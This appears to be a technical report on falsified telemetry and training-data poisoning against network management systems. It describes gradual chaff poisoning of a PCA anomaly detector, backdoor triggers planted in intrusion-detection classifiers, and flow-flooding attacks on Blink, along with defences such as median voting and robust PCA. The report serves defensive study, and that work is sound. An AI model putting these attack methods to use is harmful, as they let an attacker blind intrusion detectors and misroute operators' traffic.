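# Fake-Data and Poisoned-Telemetry Attacks on Machine-Learning Network Management, and Defences Using Redundant Independent Data Collectors

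## How learned network management uses measurements and how they can be falsified

Network management keeps a communications network running by monitoring equipment, finding faults, routing traffic, adding capacity and keeping intruders out. It depends on telemetry, the measurements that routers, hosts and software report about themselves, such as byte counters, link status, delays and logs. In a small network, an engineer can read these measurements and decide what to do, but in a large one software reads them. More and more designs also let software change the network in response, using either rules written by an engineer or a model trained on past data. Anyone who can falsify the measurements can then change how the network behaves without logging in to a router. This report covers how such attacks work and how far an operator can limit them by collecting the same information from several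 independent sources.

### One measurement on its way round the loop

A router at one end of a 10-gigabit-per-second link keeps a running count of the bytes it has sent over the link. A collector is a device or service that gathers telemetry and passes it on. It reads the counter twice, thirty seconds apart, and the second reading is 35.6 gigabytes higher. An estimator is a formula or trained model that turns telemetry into a judgement about the network's state. From these readings, a formula can calculate that the link carried about 9.5 gigabits per second, or 95 per cent of its capacity. A trained model might also forecast that the link will be full in ten minutes, or classify this much traffic as abnormal for a Tuesday.

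The controller is the software that changes the network's configuration based on the estimate. Suppose it has a rule to move a third of a link's traffic to another path whenever the link's utilisation passes 80 per cent. It sends the commands and the routers change their tables. The next pair of readings gives about 63 per cent, and the loop repeats.

Researchers often describe this loop as monitor, analyse, plan and execute. *Artificial Intelligence Framework for Network Management* (Martinez-Julia, Homma and Lopez, 2024) requires the loop in its proposed framework, AINEMA, whose parts exchange messages over a shared bus. The reference implementation is meant to cut the time for adapting resources from hours or minutes to seconds or milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to inspect each reading before the system acts on it.

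Suppose the true load is 30 per cent but the reported load is 95 per cent. The controller moves a third of the traffic off a mostly empty link, perhaps onto a busy one. If the attacker holds the false figure at 95 per cent, the next reading does not fall as it should, so the controller keeps moving a third of the remaining traffic. After three rounds, less than a third of the original traffic is left on the link. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to lower the false figure in step with the controller's moves, which requires some knowledge of the controller's rule. If the attacker instead reports 30 per cent when the true load is 95 per cent, the controller does not relieve the congestion and the dashboards show no problem.

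### Learned parts and fixed parts

Much less of this loop is learned than the research literature might suggest. The best recent account is *Research Challenges in Coupling Artificial Intelligence and Network Management* (François, Clemm and colleagues, 2026), a July draft from the Internet Research Task Force, the research counterpart of the body that writes the internet's technical standards. It reports that operators still rely on mostly fixed procedures, with the control loops and possible scenarios worked out in advance. Most machine-learning proposals remain prototypes or have only run in simulation and emulation. It names classification as the exception, since commercial products already use trained models to sort traffic flows by type or pick out attack flows.

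In the example, the counter and the collector run ordinary fixed code. The estimator is the component most likely to contain a trained model, especially if it has to recognise a kind of traffic or an anomaly. The controller is usually a rule or a conventional optimisation. Controllers that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) exist mainly in research. François and colleagues give some of the reasons, including that large neural networks are hard to debug and that an operator may have to explain an outage of emergency calls to a regulator.

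The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft *AINetOps Use Cases* (August 2026) has a more confident tone. It describes the applicability of AI as well established, and AI-based agents as a more capable version of the autonomous agents for which the IETF already has an architecture. But the framework it mentions for management with language models still keeps a human in the loop.

An attacker can use false measurements to mislead a management system whether or not it uses machine learning. For example, a false counter can change the result of the 80 per cent rule above, which involves no learning. A trained model mostly adds a second opportunity to attack, during training, and outputs that are harder to explain when they are wrong.

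### When and how an attacker can falsify a measurement

False data injection means altering or inventing measurements while the system is running, so that it misjudges the present state. The counter that shows 95 per cent on a quiet link is an example. Poisoning means corrupting the data used to train or calibrate a model, so that its later judgements are wrong. If the estimator learned what a normal evening looks like from last month's readings, an attacker who pushed those readings up a little every night has raised the level that counts as normal, and a real overload now sets off no alarm. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, also lists poisoning and attacks on a model's input as separate types.

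In practice, attacks on a model's live input and attacks on its training data overlap. Network traffic changes, so operators have to update models with fresh data, and a false reading that an attacker injects may later be used for training. False readings can also affect a fixed rule if an engineer sets its threshold from past measurements, such as last year's peak.

At either moment, an attacker can mislead the management system in three ways. The attacker can forge a report, either by sending one in the router's name or by altering a real one in transit. The attacker can corrupt a collector, which then passes on false values with valid credentials. Or the attacker can produce an induced measurement by deliberately causing a real condition, which uncompromised instruments then measure accurately.

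The third way can take little effort. *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of RON, a system that sends small probe packets between its nodes and reroutes traffic when the probes show poor performance. Someone on the path between two nodes can push the traffic elsewhere just by dropping or delaying the probes. The same reasoning applies to the systems Google and Facebook use to monitor their own traffic and pick the best-performing path. An attacker who slows the flows on one path makes the other path look better, and it is in fact better for those flows.

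### Who is in a position to do it

Meier and colleagues sort attackers into three types by position. The first controls one or more hosts (ordinary computers on the network) and can manipulate any traffic those hosts send or receive. The second intercepts traffic on one or more links and can record, modify, drop, delay or inject traffic there, but cannot break encryption. The third has the network operator's powers, including the ability to change the network's configuration, perhaps after tricking an employee into revealing a password. Meier and colleagues assume that all three know the system's code and settings and lack only secrets such as cryptographic keys.

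When a network adjusts its routing to the traffic it carries, any host that can send packets can influence the routes. Meier and colleagues compare this to the telephone fraud of the 1960s, when people used "blue boxes" to play the exchange's own control tones down the line and get free long-distance calls. Telephone companies responded by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Conventional internet routing has a similar separation, because the packets that a router forwards do not influence where it forwards them, but a network that adjusts to its traffic loses that protection.

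A host cannot change the byte counter in the example directly, but it can help to fill the link, and if the system takes quality reports from users, it can lie in its own. An attacker in the middle of a link can forge any unprotected telemetry that crosses it, and can delay even protected telemetry. An operator-level attacker can use all three methods. This scheme does not suit collectors well, because a compromised collector formally counts as a host but may have more influence over the controller than a tap on a major link.

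### What authentication stops

The usual protection against forged reports is a message authentication code. The router and the recipient share a secret key. The router computes a short check value from the key and the report, and sends it with the report. The recipient repeats the calculation and discards the report if the two values differ. Nobody without the key can produce an altered or new report that passes the check.

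Authentication establishes only that a holder of the key sent those bytes. Its benefit against a corrupted collector depends on who holds the keys. If each router signs its own readings and the collector relays them, the collector can withhold readings but cannot change them. If the collector averages the readings and signs the average, an intruder who controls it can write a false average that still carries a valid signature. Authentication does nothing against an induced measurement. If an attacker fills a link to 95 per cent, the counter correctly shows 95 per cent, so no report is false.

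In-situ operations, administration and maintenance (IOAM) lets routers write telemetry into the data packets that pass through them. These records are unencrypted, and any device on the path can change them. For networks under a single administration, the standards document *Integrity Protection of In Situ Operations, Administration, and Maintenance (IOAM) Data Fields* (Brockners, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a header with a check value and a nonce, a single-use number that helps to detect old records attached to new packets.

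Brockners and colleagues aim only to detect changes. A packet goes through many devices before it reaches one that can check it, so they see little value in trying to prevent changes along the way. The method covers six of the nine threats in their analysis: changing the data fields or their header, injecting either of them, deleting data fields, and replaying old records. It does not cover deletion of a whole telemetry header, attacks on management traffic and on data that routers export, or delay. Because exported data is not covered, a record that was sound when it left the packet still needs some other protection on its way to the collector.

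Delaying packets is another way to induce a measurement, and it takes especially little effort. Operators may apply IOAM to only a fraction of their traffic, so an attacker can identify the packets that carry telemetry and delay only those. The recorded delay is then correct for those packets but wrong for the traffic they represent, and the check value still matches. Brockners and colleagues considered redundant paths, which give some protection against delay attacks in clock synchronisation, but rejected them for IOAM because the operator wants to know about one particular path, and measuring a second path does not provide that information.

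The proposal is well advanced but not yet a standard. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, which decides on such documents, issued a last call for comments by 10 March (IESG, 2026). Version 17 was on the group's agenda for 30 April, when it needed nine more favourable or neutral positions to pass. Version 20, dated 19 July 2026, was still an Internet-Draft, a working document, and expires on 20 January 2027.

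### What several collectors add

Redundancy means having more measurements than are needed to determine the quantity of interest. Suppose five collectors measure the delay across the link and report 40, 41, 39, 40 and 400 milliseconds, where the last report is false. The mean is 112 milliseconds, although the honest collectors all measured about 40. By choosing the false reading, the attacker can set the mean to any value. The four honest readings add up to 160, so a false reading of 5*T* − 160 produces a mean of *T*. If the controller reroutes traffic when the mean exceeds 100 milliseconds, a false reading of 341 is enough to trigger rerouting.

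The median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, is 40 whatever the fifth collector reports. The results with more false readings are as follows.

| Readings (ms) | False readings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 41, 39, 40, 400 | 1 | 112 | 40 |
| 40, 41, 39, 400, 400 | 2 | 184 | 41 |
| 40, 41, 400, 400, 400 | 3 | 256.2 | 400 |

The median of 2*f* + 1 readings stays within the range of the honest ones as long as at most *f* are false. In order of size, the median is reading number *f* + 1, so at least *f* + 1 readings are no larger than it. At most *f* of those are false, so at least one honest reading is no larger than the median. Counting from the other end, at least one honest reading is no smaller. The median therefore lies between two honest readings or equals one, whichever readings are false. With five collectors, this protects against two false readings, but if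 three collectors falsely report 400, the median is 400.

The guarantee that the median stays within the honest range gives less protection when the honest readings are far apart. If the three honest collectors in the second row had measured 20, 40 and 90 milliseconds, which is quite possible if they are in different parts of the network, two false reports of 400 would have moved the median to 90.

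An attacker can also get around the rule by blocking honest reports. If the attacker controls two of the five collectors and blocks two honest ones, the controller receives three readings, two of them false. The controller could require a quorum, a minimum number of readings, before it updates, but if it requires all five, a single silent collector can stop it from updating. With seven collectors and a quorum of any five, the controller could cope with two false reports and two blocked ones at once.

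The median also does not identify which collector gave a false reading, and the number of false readings an operator can detect or correct must be calculated separately. The count also assumes that the collectors fail independently. Five collectors that all read the same router's counter amount to one source, and a flaw in shared software can make all five wrong together. Meier and colleagues include the use of many independent inputs among their countermeasures, but note that some applications cannot draw on several signals and that it is difficult to tell whether two signals are independent, so that no adversary can manipulate both. They also suggest checking a signal by active probing, which slows down a system valued for its speed.

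If an attacker really delays traffic on a link, five honest collectors will all report the same delay. Redundant collectors help in this case only if they observe different things and the attacker cannot affect most of those things.

### Advice in the two internet drafts

François and colleagues discuss these attacks briefly. They advise anyone deploying a learned system to first identify what an attacker could reach, such as the training data or the model, and what the attacker could do with it, such as "inject false training data". In one of their examples, an attacker poisons an intrusion detector's training data so that the detector misclassifies later attacks. In another, traffic with altered packet sizes and timings gets past a classifier at run time.

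The document describes the threats as worse in distributed AI, where several parties under different authorities contribute to a result. As possible remedies, it mentions authentication or trust mechanisms for the parties beforehand, and voting or proofs afterwards to validate the processing of data. These are illustrations, with no figure for how many voters a system needs and no test of whether the voters are independent. Applying voting to one operator's own collectors is a reasonable extension of what the document proposes. It also proposes safeguards that discard absurd outputs, such as a bandwidth allocation larger than the link. Those would not catch the false 95 per cent above, since moving a third of the traffic is a normal command. According to its status page in November 2026, the document had gone to the RFC Editor, which publishes such documents, and was waiting for input from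 its authors. It is due to be published as information and not as a standard.

AINEMA has less standing because it was an individual proposal, which Martinez-Julia and colleagues last revised in October 2024 and let expire in April 2025. Its one-paragraph security section concerns where information comes from and never mentions false data. AINEMA uses a channel to bring notices of outside events, such as an earthquake reported by a seismometer, into the part of the network that does the controlling. Martinez-Julia and colleagues warn that a malfunction or an attack on this channel could compromise the system. They require heavy protection for the channel but leave the countermeasures to whoever builds it. Elsewhere they require an assessment of the quality of retrieved information, but as a matter of reliability. Their format for event notices has an optional text field for the source but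 no signature field, so the channel would have to provide proof of origin.

Their own algorithm suggests why that may not be enough. When notified of an event, the software looks up the resources associated with that kind of event and, if policy allows, allocates them before any load has changed. It then compares the allocation with the measured state of the system, corrects any mismatch, and stores the corrected amount for the next event of that kind. A forged earthquake notice would thus waste some capacity until accurate load measurements led the software to correct the allocation (assuming that the comparison also catches allocations that are too large). False load measurements after a real earthquake would do more lasting harm, because the software would store the wrong amount and allocate it again at the next earthquake.

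## Slow poisoning of a backbone traffic anomaly detector

An attacker can poison a traffic monitor just by sending extra traffic. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), by researchers at Berkeley and Intel, describes both the attack and a defence. The detector it studies learns what normal traffic looks like on a backbone, the long-distance links that join a provider's sites. It is meant to catch denial-of-service floods, which send a target so much traffic that it can no longer serve anyone else. An attacker who plans a flood for next week sends extra traffic this week, so that the detector learns from it and then misses the flood.

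### How the detector learns what is normal

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) used traffic from Abilene, a research backbone in the United States with 12 sites. They counted 54 links: 15 two-way links between sites, each counted once in each direction, plus one link into the network and one out of it at every site. They averaged the traffic on each link over five-minute intervals, so a week of data is a table with 2,016 rows and 54 columns.

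Principal component analysis (PCA) uses a few numbers to summarise many quantities that vary together. Each row of the table is a point in a space with 54 dimensions, one per link. Traffic on the links tends to vary together, because most links get busy at the same hours and because traffic between two distant sites adds to every link on its way. PCA subtracts each link's average and finds the direction along which the points have the largest variance (the average squared distance from the mean), then the direction of largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the principal components. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, who proposed the detector in 2004, observed that normal backbone traffic stays close to the flat space that the first few components span. The detector keeps the first four.

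That four-dimensional space is the normal subspace. Let *y* be a new row of 54 readings, minus the averages, and let *V* be the matrix whose four columns are the unit-length components. The part of *y* inside the subspace is *VV*ᵀ*y*, and the residual, the part outside it, is *r* = *y* − *VV*ᵀ*y*. The detector raises an alarm when the squared length of *r* exceeds a threshold. A formula called the Q-statistic sets the threshold from the variance outside the subspace. A lower threshold catches more floods but raises the false positive rate, the share of normal readings that the detector wrongly flags.

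Nobody labels the training data. The method simply assumes that the training week contained no attack.

### Tilting the subspace with extra traffic

Suppose a network has two links, A and B, whose loads always rise and fall by the same amount. Plotted against each other, the training readings lie on a line at 45 degrees, and the detector keeps only that direction. A flood that adds 10 units to link A alone moves a reading 10/√2, or about 7.1 units, off the line. If the detector's threshold is 5 units, it raises an alarm.

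Now suppose the attacker spends the training week adding traffic to link A at busy times, until its load swings twice as widely as that of link B. The best-fitting line becomes flatter, rising one unit for every two units along. The same flood is now only 10/√5, or about 4.5 units, from the line, and there is no alarm. (The example holds the averages and the threshold fixed, although poisoning would shift both.)

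On Abilene, the attacker controls one site and sends useless traffic, or "chaff", along the route that the flood will later take. Because the chaff and the flood cross the same links, the chaff tilts the subspace towards the flood. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) assumes that the attacker cannot delay or discard other people's traffic, and would not falsify the routers' reports for fear of discovery. Every counter reading in the training data is therefore correct. Neither signed readings nor extra collectors on the same counters would prevent this poisoning by induced measurement.

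Huang and colleagues compared attackers with three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker adds chaff at random, for instance by tossing a coin every five minutes to decide between nothing and a fixed amount. A locally informed attacker can measure the traffic entering the network at the compromised site. When this traffic, *y*, is above its average, *ȳ*, the attacker adds (*y* − *ȳ*)^θ of chaff, where θ sets the strength. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which is impossible in practice but gives an idea of the worst case.

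Knowledge helps because PCA responds to variance. If *X* is the honest traffic on a link and *C* is the chaff, then

Var(*X* + *C*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*C*) + 2 Cov(*X*, *C*).

For random chaff, the last term is about zero. If honest traffic has a standard deviation of 10 and the chaff has a standard deviation of 5, random chaff raises the variance from 100 to 125, but chaff that rises and falls exactly with the traffic raises it to 225. Random chaff would need a standard deviation of about 11.2 to reach 225.

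Rubinstein and colleagues reported in 2008 that the detector missed 4 per cent of floods when trained on clean data. Adding an average of 4 per cent more traffic to the links on the route doubled this miss rate, and adding 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent. Huang and colleagues later reported miss rates of 3.67 per cent before poisoning and 28 per cent after a locally informed attacker added 10 per cent more traffic. In both accounts, the poisoned detector still caught roughly three quarters of floods, so an attacker with only one attempt would probably be detected. Keeping more than four components did not protect the detector.

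### Retraining on slightly worse data each week

The attacker does much better by spreading the poisoning over several weeks, a strategy the group named Boiling Frog. The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's readings, after removing any that the current detector flagged. In the first week the attacker adds so little chaff that most of it gets through this filter. The new detector's subspace then tilts slightly towards the planned flood, so the next week's filter lets through slightly more chaff. The attacker keeps increasing the amount, then in the final week stops the chaff and launches the flood.

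In the 2008 report, increasing the volume by 5 per cent a week gave the attacker a 50 per cent chance of evading the detector after three weeks. Later experiments tested weekly chaff increases of 1, 2, 5 and 15 per cent. The two faster schedules substantially raised the share of missed floods within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice. According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, the gradual method needs much less chaff and makes the attack only moderately longer.

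Removing anomalies before retraining relies on a detector that the attacker has already influenced. The attacker's progress also depends on how much past data the operator keeps. Huang and colleagues discuss a simpler detector that flags any reading more than a distance *R* from the average of its training data. Suppose an attacker controls every reading and always places it just inside the limit. If the operator retrains on the latest week alone, the average moves by *R* each week, or 5*R* in five weeks. If the operator keeps all past data, the average moves by *R*/2 in the first week, *R*/3 in the second and *R*/4 in the third. Moving it by 5*R* then takes 226 weeks, and the time needed grows exponentially with the distance.

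However, a detector that keeps all its old data also adapts more and more slowly to genuine changes in traffic. Kloft and Laskov studied more realistic ways of discarding old data in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. They found that poisoning works well against an unconstrained detector of this type, but that suitable outside constraints can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult.

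### The defence and where it stops working

An operator can either remove malicious training data or use a learning method that tolerates some of it. The Berkeley group tried removal on a spam filter. They trained the filter with and without each candidate message, tested both versions on messages with known labels, and rejected any message that made the filter substantially worse. This blocked every attack that stuffed messages with dictionary words. But the method needs a test set with reliable labels, and the backbone detector has no labels.

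For the backbone, ANTIDOTE therefore replaces ordinary PCA with PCA-Grid, an existing algorithm that looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation instead of a large variance. The median absolute deviation is the median of the readings' distances from their own median. For the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If the last reading becomes 100, the variance rises to about 1,311 while the median absolute deviation stays at 1. A few bursts of chaff can therefore tilt the subspace much less than they could with ordinary PCA.

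The new subspace also needed a new threshold. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, plotted the residuals from ordinary PCA and PCA-Grid and found that the Q-statistic would flag too much normal traffic when combined with PCA-Grid. ANTIDOTE therefore uses a threshold based on the Laplace distribution, which allows for more large values than the usual bell curve. With ordinary PCA, the two thresholds were nearly the same.

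Nelson then compared the detectors across a range of thresholds, plotting the floods each one caught against its false positive rate. On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the original detector. With 10 per cent chaff, the original detector became significantly worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse. The benefit varied by route. Ordinary PCA was consistently weak on traffic between Chicago and Los Angeles because its normal subspace was already aligned with that traffic, and PCA-Grid removed this weakness. Both methods remained moderately vulnerable on traffic that entered and left at Washington.

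Robust methods such as PCA-Grid, like the median of several collectors, tolerate bad readings only while they are a minority, and an attacker can more easily make them a majority on a backbone. Huang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can insert a few records of any kind from one who can alter every record a little. Robust methods suit the first case, but an attacker sending chaff fits the second because they can add traffic in every five-minute interval. ANTIDOTE probably did well partly because a locally informed attacker's chaff is concentrated in the busiest intervals. If the extra traffic ran steadily through most of the week, the median would move too. The counters would not distinguish this traffic from a new customer's, and a detector that did not adapt to it would also not adapt to real growth.

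These are historical results for one linear detector on one research network, and the percentages do not apply to current systems. However, any system that retrains on traffic an outsider can send has the same weakness.

### Poisoning one participant in shared training

Much of the recent work concerns classifiers that learn from labelled traffic. Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, studied intrusion detectors that several organisations or devices train together. In federated learning, each client trains a model on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a server, so no client has to reveal its traffic. The server averages the parameters, but one participant can pull this average a long way, as with the mean in the previous section.

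The researchers set up ten clients and poisoned the data of one. They ran the experiment on two public collections of network traffic, CIC and UNSW, using 1,048,575 records from each. The attacker knew the model and the training data. In label flipping, the attacker changed the labels of randomly chosen harmless records. In feature poisoning, the attacker altered the column that most influenced the classification. VagueGAN used a neural network to generate fake records. Label flipping and feature poisoning altered between 1 and 25 per cent of the client's records, and VagueGAN between 1 and 5 per cent. Each client held a tenth of the training data, so 1 per cent of its records was 0.1 per cent of the total.

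Without an attack, the shared model correctly classified 96.80 per cent of the CIC test records and 80.27 per cent of the UNSW test records. Some of the CIC results under attack are below.

| Client's records poisoned | Label flipping: accuracy | Label flipping: reported success | Feature poisoning: accuracy | Feature poisoning: reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 96.3% |
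| 4% | 94.9% | 5.4% | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 92.0% | 8.0% | 96.8% | 96.7% |

With VagueGAN, accuracy on CIC was 19.6 per cent at the lowest dose and 12.0 per cent at the highest. Nowroozi and colleagues conclude that a server would easily notice label flipping and VagueGAN because they sharply reduce accuracy, and that feature poisoning is more dangerous because it succeeds while accuracy stays high.

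The numbers do not support that conclusion well. Flipping 1 per cent of one client's labels ruined the shared model, yet flipping 4 per cent hardly affected it, which is odd. The success rate for label flipping is just the accuracy measured again with all the test labels reversed, so the two columns add up to about 100. For feature poisoning, the reported success rate almost equals the accuracy at every dose. If it is also an accuracy, measured on test records with the altered feature, a high value means that the model still classified those records correctly and the attack failed.

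The models seem to have learned very little. The clients' average loss, a measure of error, was 0.64 on CIC and 0.68 on UNSW, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every record even odds. Accuracy on CIC was exactly 96.80 per cent with no attack, with 3 per cent of labels flipped and with 25 per cent feature poisoning. It was 3.20 per cent with 10 per cent of labels flipped. The two figures add up to 100 per cent, as one would expect if the model gave every record the common label in the first three cases and the rare label in the last.

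As a defence, Nowroozi and colleagues trained the server on random selections of 50 or 400 features and reported high accuracy and low attack success. The benefit remains uncertain until it is clear what the attack success rate means.

### Backdoors that need very few records

An attacker who can plant labelled records can be much more selective than one who sends chaff. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Anomaly Detectors in Digital Twin-Based Networks* (2023), Li, Wu and colleagues described how to get chosen attack flows past a detector by adding copies of them, labelled as harmless, to the training data. They reported an average success rate above 93 per cent against three common types of model.

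A backdoor goes further because it works for any attack that carries a particular trigger. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in a neural network with five hidden layers, trained on a public dataset with more than 80 features per flow. The trigger was a change to one or two features, such as the total time between packets in one direction. The results for brute-force login attacks were as follows.

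| Training data poisoned | Triggered attacks classified as harmless | The same after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

Spelter and colleagues put the amount of poisoned data needed for a highly effective backdoor at 0.001 per cent. The backdoor in this experiment needed about five times as much, which is still only one record in 20,000. Timing features made better triggers than packet rates, although two packet-rate features together worked almost perfectly near the lowest amounts of poisoned data. In the experiments with two features, accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed at about 97 per cent, so a routine accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

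The Abilene attacker needed thousands of times more poison because all the honest traffic also helped determine the four directions that the chaff had to change. A neural network can learn a separate rule for a combination of values that is rare in honest traffic, and few or no honest records contradict that rule. Keeping bad records to a tiny minority is therefore not enough to protect it.

To find the trigger, Spelter and colleagues change one feature at a time and record the smallest change that makes most attacks look harmless. This search alone proved unreliable because clean models are also sensitive to some features, and in one test it ranked the poisoned feature 21st. They therefore repeat the search on a reference model, trained on a small set of records that they assume to be clean, and rank the features by how much the two models differ. This put the poisoned feature first in two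 of the reported examples and second in another. The pruning in the table removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger, then briefly retrains the network on clean data. It nearly always worked, but left 26 per cent of attacks undetected at the lowest dose at which the poisoning had completely succeeded.

The reference model is a form of redundancy, like the ensembles trained on separate data that a later section covers, and it helps only if the attacker has not also reached the small clean set. Other current work tries to establish which data to trust before training. *WAPP* (2026) concerns web firewalls that use live traffic to learn which requests to allow. An attacker who sends malicious requests during the learning period may get them added to the allowed list, so the system filters out untrusted observations before deriving any rules. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection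 Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that most earlier studies in its field poisoned continuously updated detectors and did not fully cover contamination of a fixed set of "normal" data during development. An operator who freezes the training set to stop gradual poisoning therefore still has to check the data already in it.

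## Fake failures and fake quality reports in traffic-driven routing

Some network systems have no training data to poison, but they react within seconds to the traffic they carry. An attacker who can send packets can therefore make them respond to a failure that never happened. Meier and colleagues describe such attacks on Blink, which routes traffic around failures; Pytheas, which picks servers and quality settings for online video; and PCC, which sets the rate at which a computer sends data. Blink and PCC are data-driven but contain no trained model, while Pytheas learns continuously from its users' reports.

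### How Blink decides that a path has failed

When a distant link breaks, routers normally find out through the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other what destinations they can reach. This can take hundreds of seconds, during which routers may keep sending traffic along the broken path. *Blink* (Holterbach, Costa Molero and colleagues, 2019) proposes detecting failures faster by watching for resent packets. Most internet applications use the protocol TCP, in which a sender resends any packet that the receiver does not acknowledge. If many senders to the same destination start resending at about the same time, the path has probably failed.

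Blink runs in programmable switches. For each destination prefix (a block of addresses), it monitors a sample of about 64 flows (a flow is the packets of one connection). If half of these flows resend packets, Blink infers a failure and sends all traffic for that prefix to a different neighbouring router.

Blink chooses the sample by computing a hash, a number derived from each flow's addresses, ports and protocol, and using it to assign the flow to one of 64 cells. Each cell holds one flow at a time. A flow loses its cell when it ends or sends no packets for two seconds, and another flow assigned to that cell can then take its place. Blink also empties all the cells every 8.5 minutes.

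### Filling the sample with flows that never end

Blink's threshold works like a majority vote. An attacker with 5 per cent of the flows would get about 3 of the 64 cells in a random draw, but needs 32. The attacker can gain the rest over time, because honest flows soon end or pause and lose their cells, while a malicious flow keeps its cell until the next reset by sending a packet at least every two seconds. Once the attacker holds 32 cells, resending packets on those flows makes Blink reroute the prefix, possibly onto a path that the attacker controls. The attacker does not need to open real connections with the destination.

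Meier and colleagues calculate the attacker's progress with the formula

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(t/T),

where *p* is the probability that a given cell holds a malicious flow after *t* seconds, *q* is the fraction of flows that are malicious, and *T* is the average time in seconds that an honest flow keeps its cell. In *t* seconds, a cell occupied only by honest flows changes hands about *t*/*T* times. Each newcomer is honest with probability 1 − *q*, so the probability that they are all honest is (1 − *q*)^(*t*/*T*). In every other case a malicious flow has entered the cell and stayed.

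They set *q* to 0.0525 and *T* to 8.37 seconds, the average for one prefix in internet traffic that the research group CAIDA recorded. The formula then gives these results.

| Seconds since the last reset | Probability that a cell is malicious | Expected malicious cells out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18% | 11 |
| 60 | 32% | 21 |
| 108 | 50% | 32 |
| 172 | 67% | 43 |
| 200 | 72% | 46 |
| 510 (next reset) | 96% | 62 |

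The attacker should therefore hold half the sample after about 108 seconds. But Meier and colleagues report an average of 172 seconds for the same values, and about 200 seconds in their simulations. Chance does not explain the gap, because the formula gives a 95 per cent probability that the attacker holds at least 32 of the 64 independent cells after about 140 seconds. The formula gives 172 seconds only if *T* is about 13.4 seconds. Meier and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they describe the simulations as matching the theory. All of these times are shorter than the 510 seconds before the reset, so the attack succeeds in each case.

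For the experiment, Meier and colleagues ran Blink's switch code in an emulated network with 2,000 legitimate and 105 malicious flows. The number of malicious flows was 5.25 per cent of the number of legitimate ones, but only 4.99 per cent of the total. Using the lower figure for *q* raises the formula's result from 108 seconds to 113, so it explains little of the discrepancy. Meier and colleagues consider 5 per cent of the traffic to a popular destination substantial but within reach of a small botnet, a set of hijacked computers under one attacker's control.

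The formula implies that an attacker who has 8.5 minutes needs only about 1.1 per cent of the flows. The attacker would need about 9 per cent if Blink emptied the cells every minute. The simulations suggest somewhat higher figures in both cases.

### The same attack on recorded traffic

In 2024, Pathak, Harish and colleagues repeated the attack in *Anomaly Detection in In-Network Fast ReRoute Systems*, using one-minute CAIDA recordings of traffic to eight prefixes. They picked real flows at random, replayed packets from them as fake resends, and mixed these into the original traffic. Releasing all the attack flows at once failed, even when there were 32 per cent as many of them as legitimate flows, but adding a few every second worked. On one busy prefix with about 15,000 legitimate flows, adding three attack flows per second fooled Blink in less than 50 seconds, using 144 attack flows in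 all.

That is about 1 per cent of the honest flows, which looks like a much smaller share than in the earlier attack, but the percentages are not directly comparable. The 15,000 flows are all those in the recording, and many had presumably ended before the attack succeeded. The attacker's share of the flows active at any moment was probably well above 1 per cent.

Congestion made the attack easier because some honest flows in the sample were already resending packets. But the lowest reported figures are hard to reconcile with Blink's threshold of 32 resending flows. For one prefix with about 2,000 flows, Pathak and colleagues put the attack traffic at 0.4 per cent, or 8 flows. About 7 of the 64 sampled flows were already resending, which brings the total to only 15. The attack would fall short of the threshold unless honest resends at times rose far above that level.

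They also attacked RouteScout, which splits a network's outgoing traffic between neighbouring routers according to the delay through each. RouteScout measures the time between the packet that opens a connection (SYN) and the acknowledgement that follows (ACK), then averages these times for each neighbour. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, 10 per cent in these tests, it changes the split. An attacker can send a SYN, wait, and then send the ACK, and RouteScout cannot tell this pair from a real one.

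If the honest pairs have an average delay *R* and the attacker adds a fraction *a* of pairs with a delay of *yR*, the new average is *R*(1 + *ay*)/(1 + *a*). With *y* = 32, adding 0.5 per cent raises the average by 15 per cent, which is enough for the attack to work, and Pathak and colleagues report success at about that level. They also report success with 2 per cent or less at *y* = 2, where the formula gives a rise of only 2 per cent. The discrepancy probably arises because their figure counts a single batch of fake pairs, which the attacker resends every few seconds. A median would have resisted both versions much better, but an average needs only a running sum and a count, which take far less of a switch's limited memory.

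### False reports from some viewers change decisions for all

*Pytheas* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) is a system that chooses settings for online video, such as the server and the bitrate. It groups viewing sessions that have similar features, such as address prefix and location. Within a group, it gives most sessions the option that currently performs best and tries other options on the rest, in case conditions have changed. Viewers' software reports the quality they get, and Pytheas uses these reports to update its choice for the group. In tests, it improved quality by up to 31 per cent on average over a leading system that predicted the best option from past sessions.

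Grouping gives Pytheas enough fresh data for quick decisions, but it also lets each viewer's reports affect the rest of the group. Suppose a group has 100 viewers on server A, each getting a quality score of 80 out of 100, while server B would give them 75. If seven of them falsely report zero, A's average falls to 74.4, and a system that only compared averages would move everyone to the worse server. Pytheas uses a more elaborate algorithm, so the number of false reports needed would differ.

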